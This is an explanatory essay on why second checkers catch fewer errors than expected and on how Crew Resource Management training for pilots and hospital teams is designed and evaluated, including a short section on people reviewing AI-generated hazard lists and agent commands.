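Misses can correlate even when the checkers have never met, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose one error in five is hard, and each checker misses 76 percent of the hard ones and 6 percent of the rest. Each checker still misses 20 percent of all errors, but almost 12 percent get past both, nearly all of them hard ones. Adding a third or fourth checker of the same kind would help less than giving the second one a different instrument or method.

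Adding a second checker can also help less than expected because each person tries less hard. If each checker misses 35 percent of errors instead of 20 percent, both miss about 12 percent even if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 24 percent, which is more than the 20 percent that one careful person would miss.

### Why two people watching the same machine catch so little more

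Skitka's experiment did not record where each partner looked, so it could not show whether the second person had stopped checking. Cymek and colleagues designed an experiment to find out. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system made 144 decisions. To check a decision fully, a participant had to click on two readings that were otherwise hidden, which let the computer record every check. Half the participants did all the checking alone, and the other half shared it with a partner at the next desk, whom they could not see or talk to. Those with partners knew that only the team's result would count.

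On average, participants who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and those with partners checked slightly less.

The pairs gained so little because each person checked fewer decisions. By the formula, if both partners had kept checking 112 decisions each, independently of one another, together they would have covered about 137. They checked only 85 each, for which the expected total is about 120. The pairs covered 125, so there is no sign that partners neglected the same decisions.

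Psychologists call this social loafing, which means making less effort on a shared task than one would alone. A second check is less likely to matter if a colleague is probably checking the same reading, and these participants had two other tasks to do, so the cause need not be laziness. Cymek and colleagues also describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. In that calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

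The study was small, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs. The automated system also never failed, so the researchers could count how often people checked it but not how many failures they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two later experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and a team's combined results were no better than one person's.

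In those experiments, some participants with partners expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their teams did better than single people. This simple remedy for loafing worked better than Skitka's prompts. It is less clear how long the effect would last outside a laboratory, where a real failure may come once in several years and there is little to give feedback on.

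### Keeping the second check independent

Reviews of double-checking are fairly discouraging. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found only nine quantitative studies from outside healthcare, including work on aviation, chemical manufacturing and proofreading. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of these studies.

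More recent work suggests that much depends on how the two people share the job. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched 320 noisy images for a rare letter E, a task modelled on reading mammograms. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, one after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and both searched as thoroughly as people working alone. A single person found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two independent people with the solo group's success rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, with three per pair compared with 1.6 per single person.

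In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped appearing, as if the partner had become tired. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, but they did not find significantly fewer targets. Pairs still outperformed single people, so a second inspector helps even when they know the first one's answer. Cymek reports a larger drop in effort in an earlier experiment, where second checkers saw a colleague's verdicts while doing other tasks.

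One likely reason pairs did well here but badly in the monitoring experiments is that a single inspector missed most of the targets, leaving many for a second to find. By contrast, people who check a reliable automated system rarely find anything, and they know that a partner is watching the same readings at the same time.

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions were not associated with accuracy. The study compared only these two kinds of pair, so it does not show how much either improves on a single controller.

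Independent checking is compatible with the rest of CRM, which encourages people to talk, if the pilots look first and talk afterwards. If the pilot flying says "I've entered BARDO, is that right?", the monitor has already heard the answer and will tend to see it on the chart. If the pilot flying instead asks "What's our next waypoint?", the monitor has to find it on the chart before the two compare answers. The European Union's AI Act similarly calls for at least two people to verify certain biometric identifications "separately".

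### Checking what an AI system has written

Reviewing the work of a current AI system often takes more than comparing a number with a gauge. If the system has listed the ways a machine could hurt someone, the reviewer has to judge each item and also think of hazards that are missing. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reading the list first makes the missing hazards harder to think of. In one of his examples, a robot cares for elderly people at home. The AI system lists mechanical failures and collisions, and the engineer checks them carefully, but neither considers a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signals.

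Siddique describes four reasons for this. The AI system's categories influence what the engineer thinks of as a hazard. Checking the items on a list is a bounded task with visible progress, so it crowds out the open-ended search for hazards that aren't on the list. An engineer who does find a new hazard may doubt it because the AI system did not mention it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the review. The first three reasons raise *ρ* in the formula, because they make the engineer miss the same hazards as the AI system. Lack of time raises *p*, because it makes the engineer miss more hazards of every kind.

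His preferred remedy resembles blind double-checking. The engineer and the AI each analyse the machine without seeing the other's work, and a lead engineer then combines the two lists. Alternatively, the engineer writes a list first and asks the AI what is missing from it. Both methods take more of the engineer's time than reviewing a finished draft, which is a serious drawback if saving time was the reason for using AI.

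Siddique's argument is theoretical, and he did not test these arrangements on engineers. He estimates, but did not measure, that reviewers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort verifying what the AI system found. He also assumes in his model that the four effects multiply. The best support he cites for the general worry is a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI system's abilities, its help lowered their performance by 19 percentage points. The experiment used a model from 2023, and newer systems can do much more, so that task may no longer cause trouble. But the consultants had difficulty because they could not tell when the AI system was wrong, and people get less practice at noticing errors when a system makes fewer of them.

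The blind inspection and rail experiments make Siddique's remedy plausible, although their participants were checking letters and trains. A team that approves an AI coding agent's actions could apply the remedy by reading each proposed command and predicting what it will do before reading the agent's explanation. If two engineers both start with an explanation that is convincing but wrong, they will probably both approve the command, even though it may seem to have been checked twice.

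## Training the skills and keeping them

CRM training has to teach skills and then maintain them. A first officer can learn the five steps of graded assertion in a few minutes, but using them on a tired captain close to the ground takes practice. A pilot who last practised three years ago may have lost the habit.

### Building a course

The steps below follow the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), the US regulator's guidance for airlines, with an invented airline as the example.

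1. Find out what crews need. The airline surveys pilots and managers, observes ordinary flights and reads its incident reports. It learns that monitoring pilots often see the speed creep up on an approach and say nothing.
2. Choose a few skills that an instructor can observe. Whether a pilot "communicates well" is a matter of opinion, but anyone in the cockpit can hear whether the monitoring pilot called out "Speed". Trainers call such actions behavioural markers.
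3. Teach the ideas in a classroom. Pilots discuss why people stay silent, watch videos of good and bad crews, and try out the callouts in role-play.
4. Practise in a simulator, with a complete crew in their normal roles.
5. Debrief, with the pilots analysing their own performance.
6. Repeat the training regularly, and have check airmen look for the same callouts on ordinary flights.

The FAA advises airlines to train instructors and check airmen before anyone else. If a check airman tells a first officer to stop chattering a month after the first officer's course, the course was probably wasted. The FAA also wants pilots' manuals to state that nobody will face repercussions for questioning a colleague's decision.

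Much of the practice should cover routine flying, so that the skills are already habits when an emergency happens. A pilot in an emergency is unlikely to stop, think back to a course and choose a suitable behaviour.

### One simulator session

Since the mid-1970s, airlines have used line-oriented flight training (LOFT), which simulates a full trip in real time without interruption. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) includes a sample scenario of a winter flight out of Seattle.

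The session begins with a briefing, in which the instructor tells the crew to act during the flight as if the instructor were absent, except when speaking as a controller, dispatcher or flight attendant. The instructor covers CRM by asking questions, such as how far a first officer should press a view the captain disagrees with, rather than by lecturing.

The crew then gets the paperwork for a real flight, including weather reports, fuel figures and the maintenance log. They have to plan for de-icing and choose an alternate airport. Observers on ordinary flights have found that crews deal with 40 percent of the risks before take-off, so this part is worth keeping even though skipping it would save simulator time.

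One engine fails to speed up properly when the crew starts it, then starts normally on the second attempt. This problem is simple because it doesn't affect the rest of the flight. The crew taxis in poor visibility and takes off near rising ground. During the cruise, an engine suffers a severe compressor stall, a breakdown in the airflow through it. This problem is complex because the crew can't repair the engine with a checklist and has to manage without it until landing. One pilot flies while the other works through the checklists. They decide they can't return to Seattle, work out the time and distance to Eugene, Oregon, and prepare the cabin crew for a possible evacuation.

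The instructor doesn't step in when the crew makes a mistake, because noticing and correcting mistakes is one of the skills the crew is practising. If the crew chooses an airport that isn't in the script, the instructor has to go along with it. Scenario designers should also avoid adding so many failures that they overwhelm the crew, because that teaches little and makes the flight hard to believe.

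Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) is "no-jeopardy", meaning that nobody passes or fails. However, a pilot who performs badly must complete extra training before flying passengers again, so some pilots may still treat the session as a test and fly to please the instructor.

### What happens in the debriefing

In the debriefing, the pilots are supposed to speak first and do most of the analysis, while the instructor asks questions and plays back parts of the recording. United's Cliff Lawson told NASA that this self-critique was among the most valuable parts of the training, because pilots could see how their own style affected the rest of the crew. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined studies from several fields and found that debriefs improved performance by about a quarter on average.

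In practice, debriefings often fell short of the plan. Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe recorded 36 of them at five large US airlines in 1994 and 1995 for *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*. The debriefings lasted 31 minutes on average, and the shortest took eight. Crews typically spent about a third of the time watching video, which left some 20 minutes to discuss a flight of about two hours. With two-pilot crews, the instructor talked more than both pilots together. After a pilot spoke, the instructor spoke next 80 percent of the time, so the pilots rarely discussed anything with each other. Only one instructor tried to have the crew lead.

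Instructors scored worst at explaining how the debriefing would work and what they expected of the crew, though explaining this takes about a minute. Most crews spent about two hours practising manoeuvres between the LOFT flight and the debriefing, so some pilots said they had trouble remembering what had happened in the flight. Instructors also held longer debriefings for crews who had flown badly, so good crews had less chance to work out what they had done well.

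Crews analysed the flight in more depth when instructors encouraged them to (correlation 0.72). Dismukes and colleagues take this as evidence that the technique works. It probably does, but one person scored both the instructors and the crews from the same recordings, and a lively discussion could have raised both scores. The study also did not follow the pilots after training, so it cannot show whether better debriefings led to better flying.

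### How the courses changed

Writers on CRM usually divide its history into six generations, each a response to a weakness in the courses before it. The dates in this table come from Pollitt and colleagues, and most of the weaknesses listed come from Helmreich and colleagues.

| Period | What was new | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to early 1980s | Seminars on each pilot's management style | Pilots called them "charm school" and learned little about what to do in a cockpit |
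| Mid-1980s | Teamwork, briefings, stress and decision making | Better received, but pilots still complained of "psycho-babble" |
| Early 1990s | Joint courses with cabin crew and others, and modules on automation and command | The wider audience may have diluted the focus on error |
| Mid-1990s | CRM inside technical training and checklists | Crews could follow the steps without knowing their purpose |
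| Late 1990s | Error management | Gave less attention to problems that the crew did not cause |
| Early 2000s onwards | Threat and error management, later joined by resilience | Critics say that it assumes crews can foresee most threats |

At a second NASA workshop in 1986, working groups predicted that separate CRM courses would eventually become part of ordinary flight training. The US regulator moved in that direction in 1990 with a voluntary scheme that gave airlines more freedom over their training if they provided CRM and LOFT to all flight crews. Some airlines went further and wrote CRM behaviours into their checklists.

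Helmreich and colleagues suspected that the purpose of CRM had been forgotten. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better." This is true but leaves out the reason for working together, which is to reduce errors and the harm they do. Error management was an attempt to make that purpose explicit again. They hoped it would appeal even to pilots who disliked everything else about CRM, since it is hard to argue that errors don't matter.

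The latest additions to the training deal with events that nobody planned for. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, researchers and regulators paid more attention to how crews cope with surprise. In 2015 European regulators added startle, surprise and resilience to the syllabus. Resilience here means the ability to adapt and keep performing when conditions are uncertain. It is harder to teach than a callout, because an instructor can't easily point to the moment a crew was resilient.

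Pollitt and colleagues doubt that the generations of CRM were ever distinct, and describe a "slow, piecemeal evolution". Older evidence supports their view. In 1999, some airlines were still running second-generation courses while Continental was teaching error management. The US armed forces still organise their training around seven skills they chose in the 1990s. A proposed seventh generation, which would extend CRM to senior management and departments outside flight operations, is not widely accepted.

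### Pilots who rejected the training, and attitudes that slipped back

A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM from the start. According to Helmreich and colleagues, any chief pilot could name them, and other pilots called them Cowboys, Boomerangs or Drongos. Remedial courses did little good. The training therefore does not help the pilots who need it most, and first officers still have to fly with them.

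Pilots who accepted CRM did not always practise it. Observers saw some skip checks on each other's flight-computer entries and others keep reprogramming the computer in busy airspace, where courses had told them to fly by hand.

When the researchers surveyed pilots several years after their first course, support for some basic ideas had also slipped, even where pilots had attended refresher courses. This suggests that refreshers may only slow the decline. The FAA is more optimistic. It warns in its guidance that attitudes revert without recurrent training, which suggests that refreshers prevent the decline.

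Helmreich and colleagues could only guess at what caused the decline, but they suggested weak support from managers, check airmen who did not reinforce the training, and courses broadened to suit so many groups that they no longer suited any. The first two seem easier to fix than the third, and neither requires more classroom time. The decline may also matter less than it appears to, because attitudes predict behaviour imperfectly. The same researchers report that observers saw crews behave better after programmes that combined LOFT with recurrent training.

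### The 2026 critique

Pollitt and colleagues argue that too much CRM training is now done mainly for compliance. Their paper is a narrative review and position paper, so they chose sources by judgement to make a case, without a fixed search. Among other complaints, they say that instructors lecture from old presentations and that some airlines replace the classroom with video calls or e-learning. Pilots can learn about fatigue from a screen, but they can't practise challenging a captain when they are working through slides on their own.

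They also criticise how airlines design the courses. At many airlines only pilots design them, and knowing how to fly does not make someone good at teaching teamwork. Regulators make the job harder by adding topics after major accidents without rethinking the rest. Suppose a one-day course has six hours of teaching and 12 topics, or 30 minutes for each. Three more topics cut that to 24 minutes, and the topics that lose time may be the ones that crews use every day. The syllabus lists often include topics with no detail on what to teach, so a small airline with no psychologist on staff has to work it out alone or hire a contractor.

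The UK Civil Aviation Authority substantially rewrote its handbook for CRM trainers in 2023, but the US Federal Aviation Administration still lists its 2004 guidance as active.

Pollitt and colleagues make five proposals:

- Put psychologists and specialists in teaching on the teams that design courses.
- Set up lasting collaboration between universities and airlines.
- Give trainers better access to research and to each other.
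- Judge courses by what crews do afterwards and by long-term results, instead of by whether participants enjoyed them.
- Share materials between airlines, so that small ones can afford good courses.

The proposals are sensible, though the case that training has got worse rests largely on practitioners' opinions. The reviewers include CRM trainers, who know the courses well but would benefit from more support for trainers. They note that there are few recent studies and call for a thorough survey of practitioners. The fourth proposal seems the most urgent, because without it an airline that adopted the other four could not tell whether they had helped.

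### Choices for a programme designer

A designer first has to decide whether to teach CRM separately or as part of technical training. The case for integration is that a pilot with a failed engine has to run the checklist and divide the work at the same time. In 1999 US airlines generally agreed that integration improved training, but they had no data to prove it. The case for a separate course is that people also need to learn why the behaviours matter, and to learn about subjects such as stress that don't fit naturally into an engine-failure exercise. Helmreich and colleagues found that most pilots believed they made decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal flight, a belief that a lesson on stress could correct. A short separate course followed by integrated practice would meet both needs. The FAA recommends roughly this approach, though nobody seems to have tested it against the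 alternatives.

The next decision is how realistic the simulator needs to be. For recurrent LOFT, the FAA wants the most realistic full flight simulator available. These are expensive, and a cheaper exercise may teach teamwork just as well. Pollitt and colleagues cite work by Johan Bergström and others, who argue that physical realism helps people learn procedures and technical skills, while simpler simulations can be as good or better for practising coordination and problem solving. To teach coordination, an exercise has to make people depend on each other as they do at work. Two pilots at a table can practise this if one has the weather, the other has the fuel figures, and they have five minutes to choose an airport, though they can't learn there how a real aircraft handles on one engine. Cheaper exercises matter most to small airlines and to other industries that have no simulators. The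 FAA also accepts role-play and group problem solving where no simulator is available.

Finally, the designer can use fixed scenarios or unpredictable ones. Pilots talk to each other about the sessions, and according to Inside Science they can often guess from the pattern of a session what is about to fail. A crew that expects an engine failure does not practise responding to a surprise.

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared predictable and unpredictable training in a simulator. The study split 21 airline pilots into two groups, each with half an hour of flying, according to the Delft abstract *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*. The researchers told one group which control problems to expect, while the other faced more varied problems and had to work out each one as it happened. PsyPost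 (2018) reports that the second group used throttle and airspeed more effectively in a surprise test. This is direct evidence for unpredictable training, but the study was small and those two results concern how pilots handled the aircraft. It is a reasonable guess that surprises in training also improve how a crew shares information.

Fixed scenarios are still useful for teaching a procedure and for grading pilots, since it would be unfair to give one crew a harder flight than another. The FAA describes a way to vary a scenario while keeping it fair. One airline rates each event from 1 to 5, so that a normal descent scores 1, a late change of runway 3 and wind shear 5. The designer keeps the total within a set range, such as 35 to 45, by swapping events. The instructor can also choose among several faults of similar difficulty on the day, so that a crew that has heard about the scenario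 from colleagues still doesn't know which fault to expect.

Adding the ratings assumes that events are no harder together than apart, which is doubtful. A runway change that is a minor nuisance on a quiet approach becomes a serious problem with an engine out. The FAA recommends trying the scenario on at least two real crews before using it, which should reveal such combinations.

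## Measuring whether the training worked

Suppose an airline has put its pilots through a course because too many of them had noticed an approach getting too fast and said nothing. To find out whether the course worked, most evaluators would use training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level framework.

| Level | Question | How the airline might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Did the pilots find the course useful? | A questionnaire on the last afternoon |
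| Learning | Did their knowledge or attitudes change? | A test on speed limits, and a survey on whether first officers should correct captains |
| Behaviour | Do they act differently at work? | Observers on ordinary flights count how often the monitoring pilot calls out "Speed" |
| Results | Is the airline safer? | Records of unstable approaches, injuries and accidents |

Each level matters more than the one before it and is harder to measure. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee one at the next, because a pilot can enjoy the course without learning anything, or learn the callout but never make it. It still makes sense to measure more than one level, because if approaches are no safer a year later, the airline will want to know whether the pilots stayed silent or spoke up to no effect.

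### Rating what a crew does

Assessors rate people on the behavioural markers that the course taught, using a scale that describes the behaviour that matches each score. Here is an invented scale for the marker "calling out deviations".

| Score | What the monitoring pilot does when the speed passes the agreed limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing |
| 2 | Hints at it ("Bit of a tailwind today") or mentions it late |
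| 3 | Calls "Speed" straight away |
| 4 | Calls "Speed" straight away, checks for a correction, and speaks more firmly if none follows |

The systems used to rate crew behavior have a dozen or more behavioral markers, grouped under skills such as decision making and situation awareness. Hospitals have their own versions, including the Team Emergency Assessment Measure and T-NOTECHS, a scale for trauma teams.

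Even with written descriptions, assessors disagree. One may miss a quiet remark that the other hears, or give a crew high marks for communication because it landed smoothly. The simplest check is to have two people rate the same crews, but the percentage of ratings they agree on can be misleading. Suppose two assessors watch videos of 100 crews and each fails ten. Both fail the same four crews and pass the same 84, so they agree 88 percent of the time. But two people who each failed ten crews at random would agree 82 percent of the time on average, because both would pass most of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

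Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two assessors in the example have a kappa of only one third. A crew that fails with one of them has a 40 percent chance of failing with the other, so an airline could not fairly ground a pilot based on either assessor's judgment alone.

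Assessors usually agree more after they have rated the same videos and discussed where their ratings differed. Both this preparation and the observation itself take time. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome* (Morgan, Hadi and colleagues, 2015), a study of aviation-style training in three British operating theatres, two trained observers watched 72 complete operations. Assessors who agree may still be wrong. If they know which crews have taken the course, they may expect those crews to do better and mark them higher. Showing assessors videos without telling them which crews were trained is a good way to prevent this.

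High ratings are useful only if they go with safer work. *Reliability of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale* offers some evidence that they do. It cites studies in which medical teams with better non-technical skills followed resuscitation protocols more closely and resolved operating-room crises faster, though the resuscitations and crises were simulated.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

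Airlines have too few accidents for accident counts to replace ratings as a measure of CRM training. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights should expect five accidents in ten years, or 2.5 if the training halves the risk.

The actual number of accidents will vary by chance. If they happen independently, the probability of exactly *k* accidents when *m* are expected follows the Poisson distribution, *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ/*k*!, which gives these figures.

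| Accidents in ten years | Probability if training does nothing | Probability if training halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 8% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 21% |
| 4 | 18% | 13% |
| 5 or more | 56% | 11% |

Even if the course had no effect, an airline would have a 12 percent chance of two or fewer accidents in the following decade, and might well credit the course for the low number. The airline might also abandon training that works, because it would still have an 11 percent chance of five or more accidents if the course halved the risk.

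Researchers usually want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. Here that means one accident or none, and a course that halves the risk would produce that result only 29 percent of the time. Even 29 percent is optimistic, because it assumes that the airline knows its old accident rate exactly. If the airline has to estimate that rate from its own record, it needs data covering about 46 accidents before the course and 23 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At 500,000 flights a year, collecting that data would take roughly 90 years before the course and another 90 after it.

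Pooling data from many airlines gives researchers more accidents to study but no comparison group, because the law now requires CRM training for all of them. Comparing the industry before and after 1980 doesn't help much either, because aircraft, simulators, air traffic control and the systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground all improved over the same decades.

Airlines can instead count crew errors, which are more common than accidents. Merritt and Klinect's observers recorded about three errors per flight, so 200 observed flights would yield about 600. But fewer errors mean fewer accidents only if crews have got better at avoiding or catching the errors that cause accidents.

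### What the reviews found

In *Does crew resource management training work?*, Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. They sorted the evidence by Kirkpatrick's four levels of evaluation, which are trainees' reactions, learning, behaviour and results for the organisation. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed within and across industries. The researchers could not determine whether the training had made any organisation safer. A 2001 review had reached the same conclusion.

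O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined the results of 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) did the same for 20 studies in acute hospital care. Participants gave the courses an average of 4.25 out of 5. For the other levels, the researchers calculated an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The last column below gives *d* in a more familiar form, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

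| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.05 | 85% |
| Attitudes | 0.22 | 59% |
| Behaviour | 1.25 | 89% |

They found too little evidence to support an effect on patients, or any long-term effect.

Attitudes changed little even though behaviour changed a lot, possibly because most nurses and doctors already agreed that communication matters, which left little room for improvement on a questionnaire. But the earlier meta-analysis found a large effect on attitudes, so the difference could also come from the choice of questions or the people who answered them.

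Training probably changes behaviour less on an ordinary shift than the large measured effect suggests. People who know that an assessor is watching tend to do what the course taught them, particularly soon after it ends. Most people who evaluate CRM courses also designed or taught them, so they have a reason to hope for good results and perhaps to leave bad ones unpublished. O'Dea and colleagues called for more precise measures and stronger research designs.

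### Stated attitudes and reaction times

Another weakness of questionnaires is that someone who has just finished a safety course knows what answers the instructor would like. Marquardt, Hoebel and Lud (2021) tried to get around this in *Safety culture transformation* by asking people about their attitudes directly and also giving them the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times.

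One of their three studies evaluated a two-day CRM course for German workers who assembled gearboxes. In the reaction-time test, words appeared on a screen and the worker sorted them by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. For part of the test, one key stood for "I" and carefulness, and the other for colleagues and carelessness. Then the pairings switched, and "I" shared a key with carelessness. A worker who associates themselves with being careful should find the first pairing easier. The score is the difference between the average reaction times for the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the reaction times. If a worker averaged 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 820 with the second, and the standard deviation was 300, the score would be 0.4.

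The other two studies covered students on a laboratory safety course and students on a safety ethics course. Only the ethics study had an untrained group. Each row in this table gives average scores before and after training. A higher score means a safer attitude, except on the car workers' questionnaire, where a lower score means a safer one.

| Group | Stated attitude | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|
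| Laboratory safety, 2 hours | 3.65 → 3.88 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| CRM for car workers, 2 days | 2.15 → 1.99 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Safety ethics, 12 weeks | 2.37 → 3.39 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| No training (ethics study) | 1.68 → 3.63 | 0.80 → 0.78 |

Stated attitudes improved significantly in all three trained groups, but reaction-time scores did not. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that training can change the attitudes people state but not those inferred from their reaction times.

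The last row of the table makes even the first half of that conclusion doubtful. The untrained students' stated attitudes improved more than the trained students' did, though the difference between the groups was not significant. Only 14 untrained students took both tests, so this could be luck, and the researchers suggest that answering the questions once may have influenced the answers a year later. Without the untrained group, the ethics course would have looked like a clear success. The study of car workers had no untrained group, because the training was compulsory for everyone in the unit.

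It is also unclear how much the reaction-time scores mean. They are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and they sometimes predict what people do. In a study of 35 Australian pilots, an implicit preference for risk correlated with risky behaviour such as flying too low (0.42). Among 68 Japanese nursing students, however, stated attitudes predicted breaches of safety rules (a correlation of −0.47) and implicit attitudes did not (−0.05). Researchers still disagree about whether the test measures unconscious attitudes at all.

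The version for car workers fits CRM particularly badly because it compares the worker with their colleagues. If a course persuaded someone that they make mistakes like everyone else, or taught them to trust their workmates, their score would, if anything, fall. The unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the course failed. It would be poor evidence of failure anyway, because only 46 of the 81 workers took the test both times, and a modest change could easily go undetected in a group that small.

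### Two hospital studies with different answers

Hospitals can measure results in a way that airlines can't, because patients die far more often than airliners crash. In the best-known study, before the training began, about 17 of every 1,000 patients died within 30 days of major surgery. That is 17,000 per million, compared with the hypothetical airline's one accident per million flights.

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) examines CRM-based training for surgical teams at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The training began in 2006. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other over safety risks and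 to use a checklist for briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Trainers coached the teams by telephone every quarter for a year.

Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, tested a CRM course in labour wards. They randomly assigned seven American hospitals to receive the training and eight to carry on as before. Staff from the seven hospitals took a course for instructors, then trained their colleagues, 1,307 people in all. The researchers counted the deliveries with at least one of ten bad outcomes, from the death of the mother to a severe tear.

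| | Surgical teams | Labour wards |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 74 trained, 34 not yet trained | 7 trained, 8 untrained |
| Cases | 182,409 operations | 28,536 deliveries |
| How hospitals were assigned | Managers' preferences and scheduling | At random |
| Support after the course | A year of coaching | Help with forming teams |
| Outcome | Deaths within 30 days, per 1,000 operations | Deliveries with a bad outcome |
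| Trained hospitals | 17 → 14 | 9.0% → 8.3% |
| Untrained hospitals | 15 → 14 | 9.4% → 7.2% |

In the surgical study, observed deaths fell by 18 percent in trained hospitals and 7 percent in the others, and only the larger fall was statistically significant. In the labour wards, bad outcomes fell in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant. If Nielsen and colleagues had looked only at the trained hospitals, they might have reported an improvement.

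### How far to trust the surgical result

The trained surgical hospitals started with two more deaths per 1,000 operations than the others, and both groups finished at 14 per 1,000. The trained hospitals' extra improvement therefore equals the initial gap. Some of them may have had a bad year before the training and then returned to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Neily and colleagues tried to address this by comparing hospitals that started with similar death rates, size and complexity. Deaths fell about 50 percent faster in trained hospitals than in untrained ones, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 107 percent. Before matching, the fall in trained hospitals was about two and a half times that in untrained ones, so much of the apparent benefit came from differences between the hospitals. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how keen the managers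 were. Regional directors ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that went first may have been the most likely to improve even without training.

There is better evidence that the training helped: deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each quarter that a hospital spent in the programme, and hospitals with more briefings and debriefings saw larger falls. The briefings could plausibly have prevented deaths, since staff described discovering in them that a patient was taking blood thinners or still needed clearance from a heart specialist. But keen hospitals might have held more briefings and also reduced deaths in other ways. The hospitals also reported their own briefings, and nobody audited the reports.

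*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that surgical complications fell too. This finding adds less evidence than an independent study would, because the data come from the same programme.

### How far to trust the labour-ward result

The labour-ward trial is harder to dismiss because it used random assignment and because five of its researchers part-owned a company that was going to provide team training. They had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

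The trial was much less sensitive than its 28,536 deliveries suggest, however. Women who give birth in the same hospital share its staff and habits, so another delivery there tells researchers less than a delivery somewhere new. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC, where *n* is the number of deliveries per hospital and ICC is the intracluster correlation. The ICC is 0 if outcomes within a hospital are no more alike than outcomes across hospitals, and 1 if all outcomes within a hospital are the same. The trial recorded 20,863 deliveries after the training, or about 1,391 per hospital, and the ICC was 0.015. This gives a design effect of about 22, so the 20,863 deliveries provided roughly as much information as 950 unrelated ones.

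As a result, the margin of error for the difference between the groups ran from −5.6 to 3.2 percentage points, when the rates themselves were only about 8 percent. The training could have done much good or harm without the trial detecting it. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that a future trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 40 percent reduction.

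The researchers also timed staff on 11 tasks and found a significant difference in one. After a decision to perform an immediate caesarean, trained hospitals took 21 minutes to make the first incision, compared with 33 at untrained hospitals. With 11 comparisons, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. But the trained hospitals had each set up an emergency team for such situations, so the difference may well be real. If so, the new teams could have caused it, rather than better communication.

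### Why the answers might differ

The simplest explanation is that the surgical teams got more training. They had a year of coaching, while the labour wards had about four hours of lessons and 120 days to train everyone and put the methods into practice. The researchers then counted outcomes for only five months. Nielsen and colleagues report that the hospital that coordinated their trial saw a clear fall in bad outcomes only after 9 to 12 months.

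The choice of outcome may also matter. Most of the bad outcomes in the labour wards were severe tears and unplanned admissions of babies to intensive care, and a briefing seems unlikely to prevent many tears. When the researchers left out both, the rate of other bad outcomes was 2.2 percent in untrained hospitals and 2.3 percent in trained ones. There was still no sign of a benefit, though the margin of error remained wide for such a small rate.

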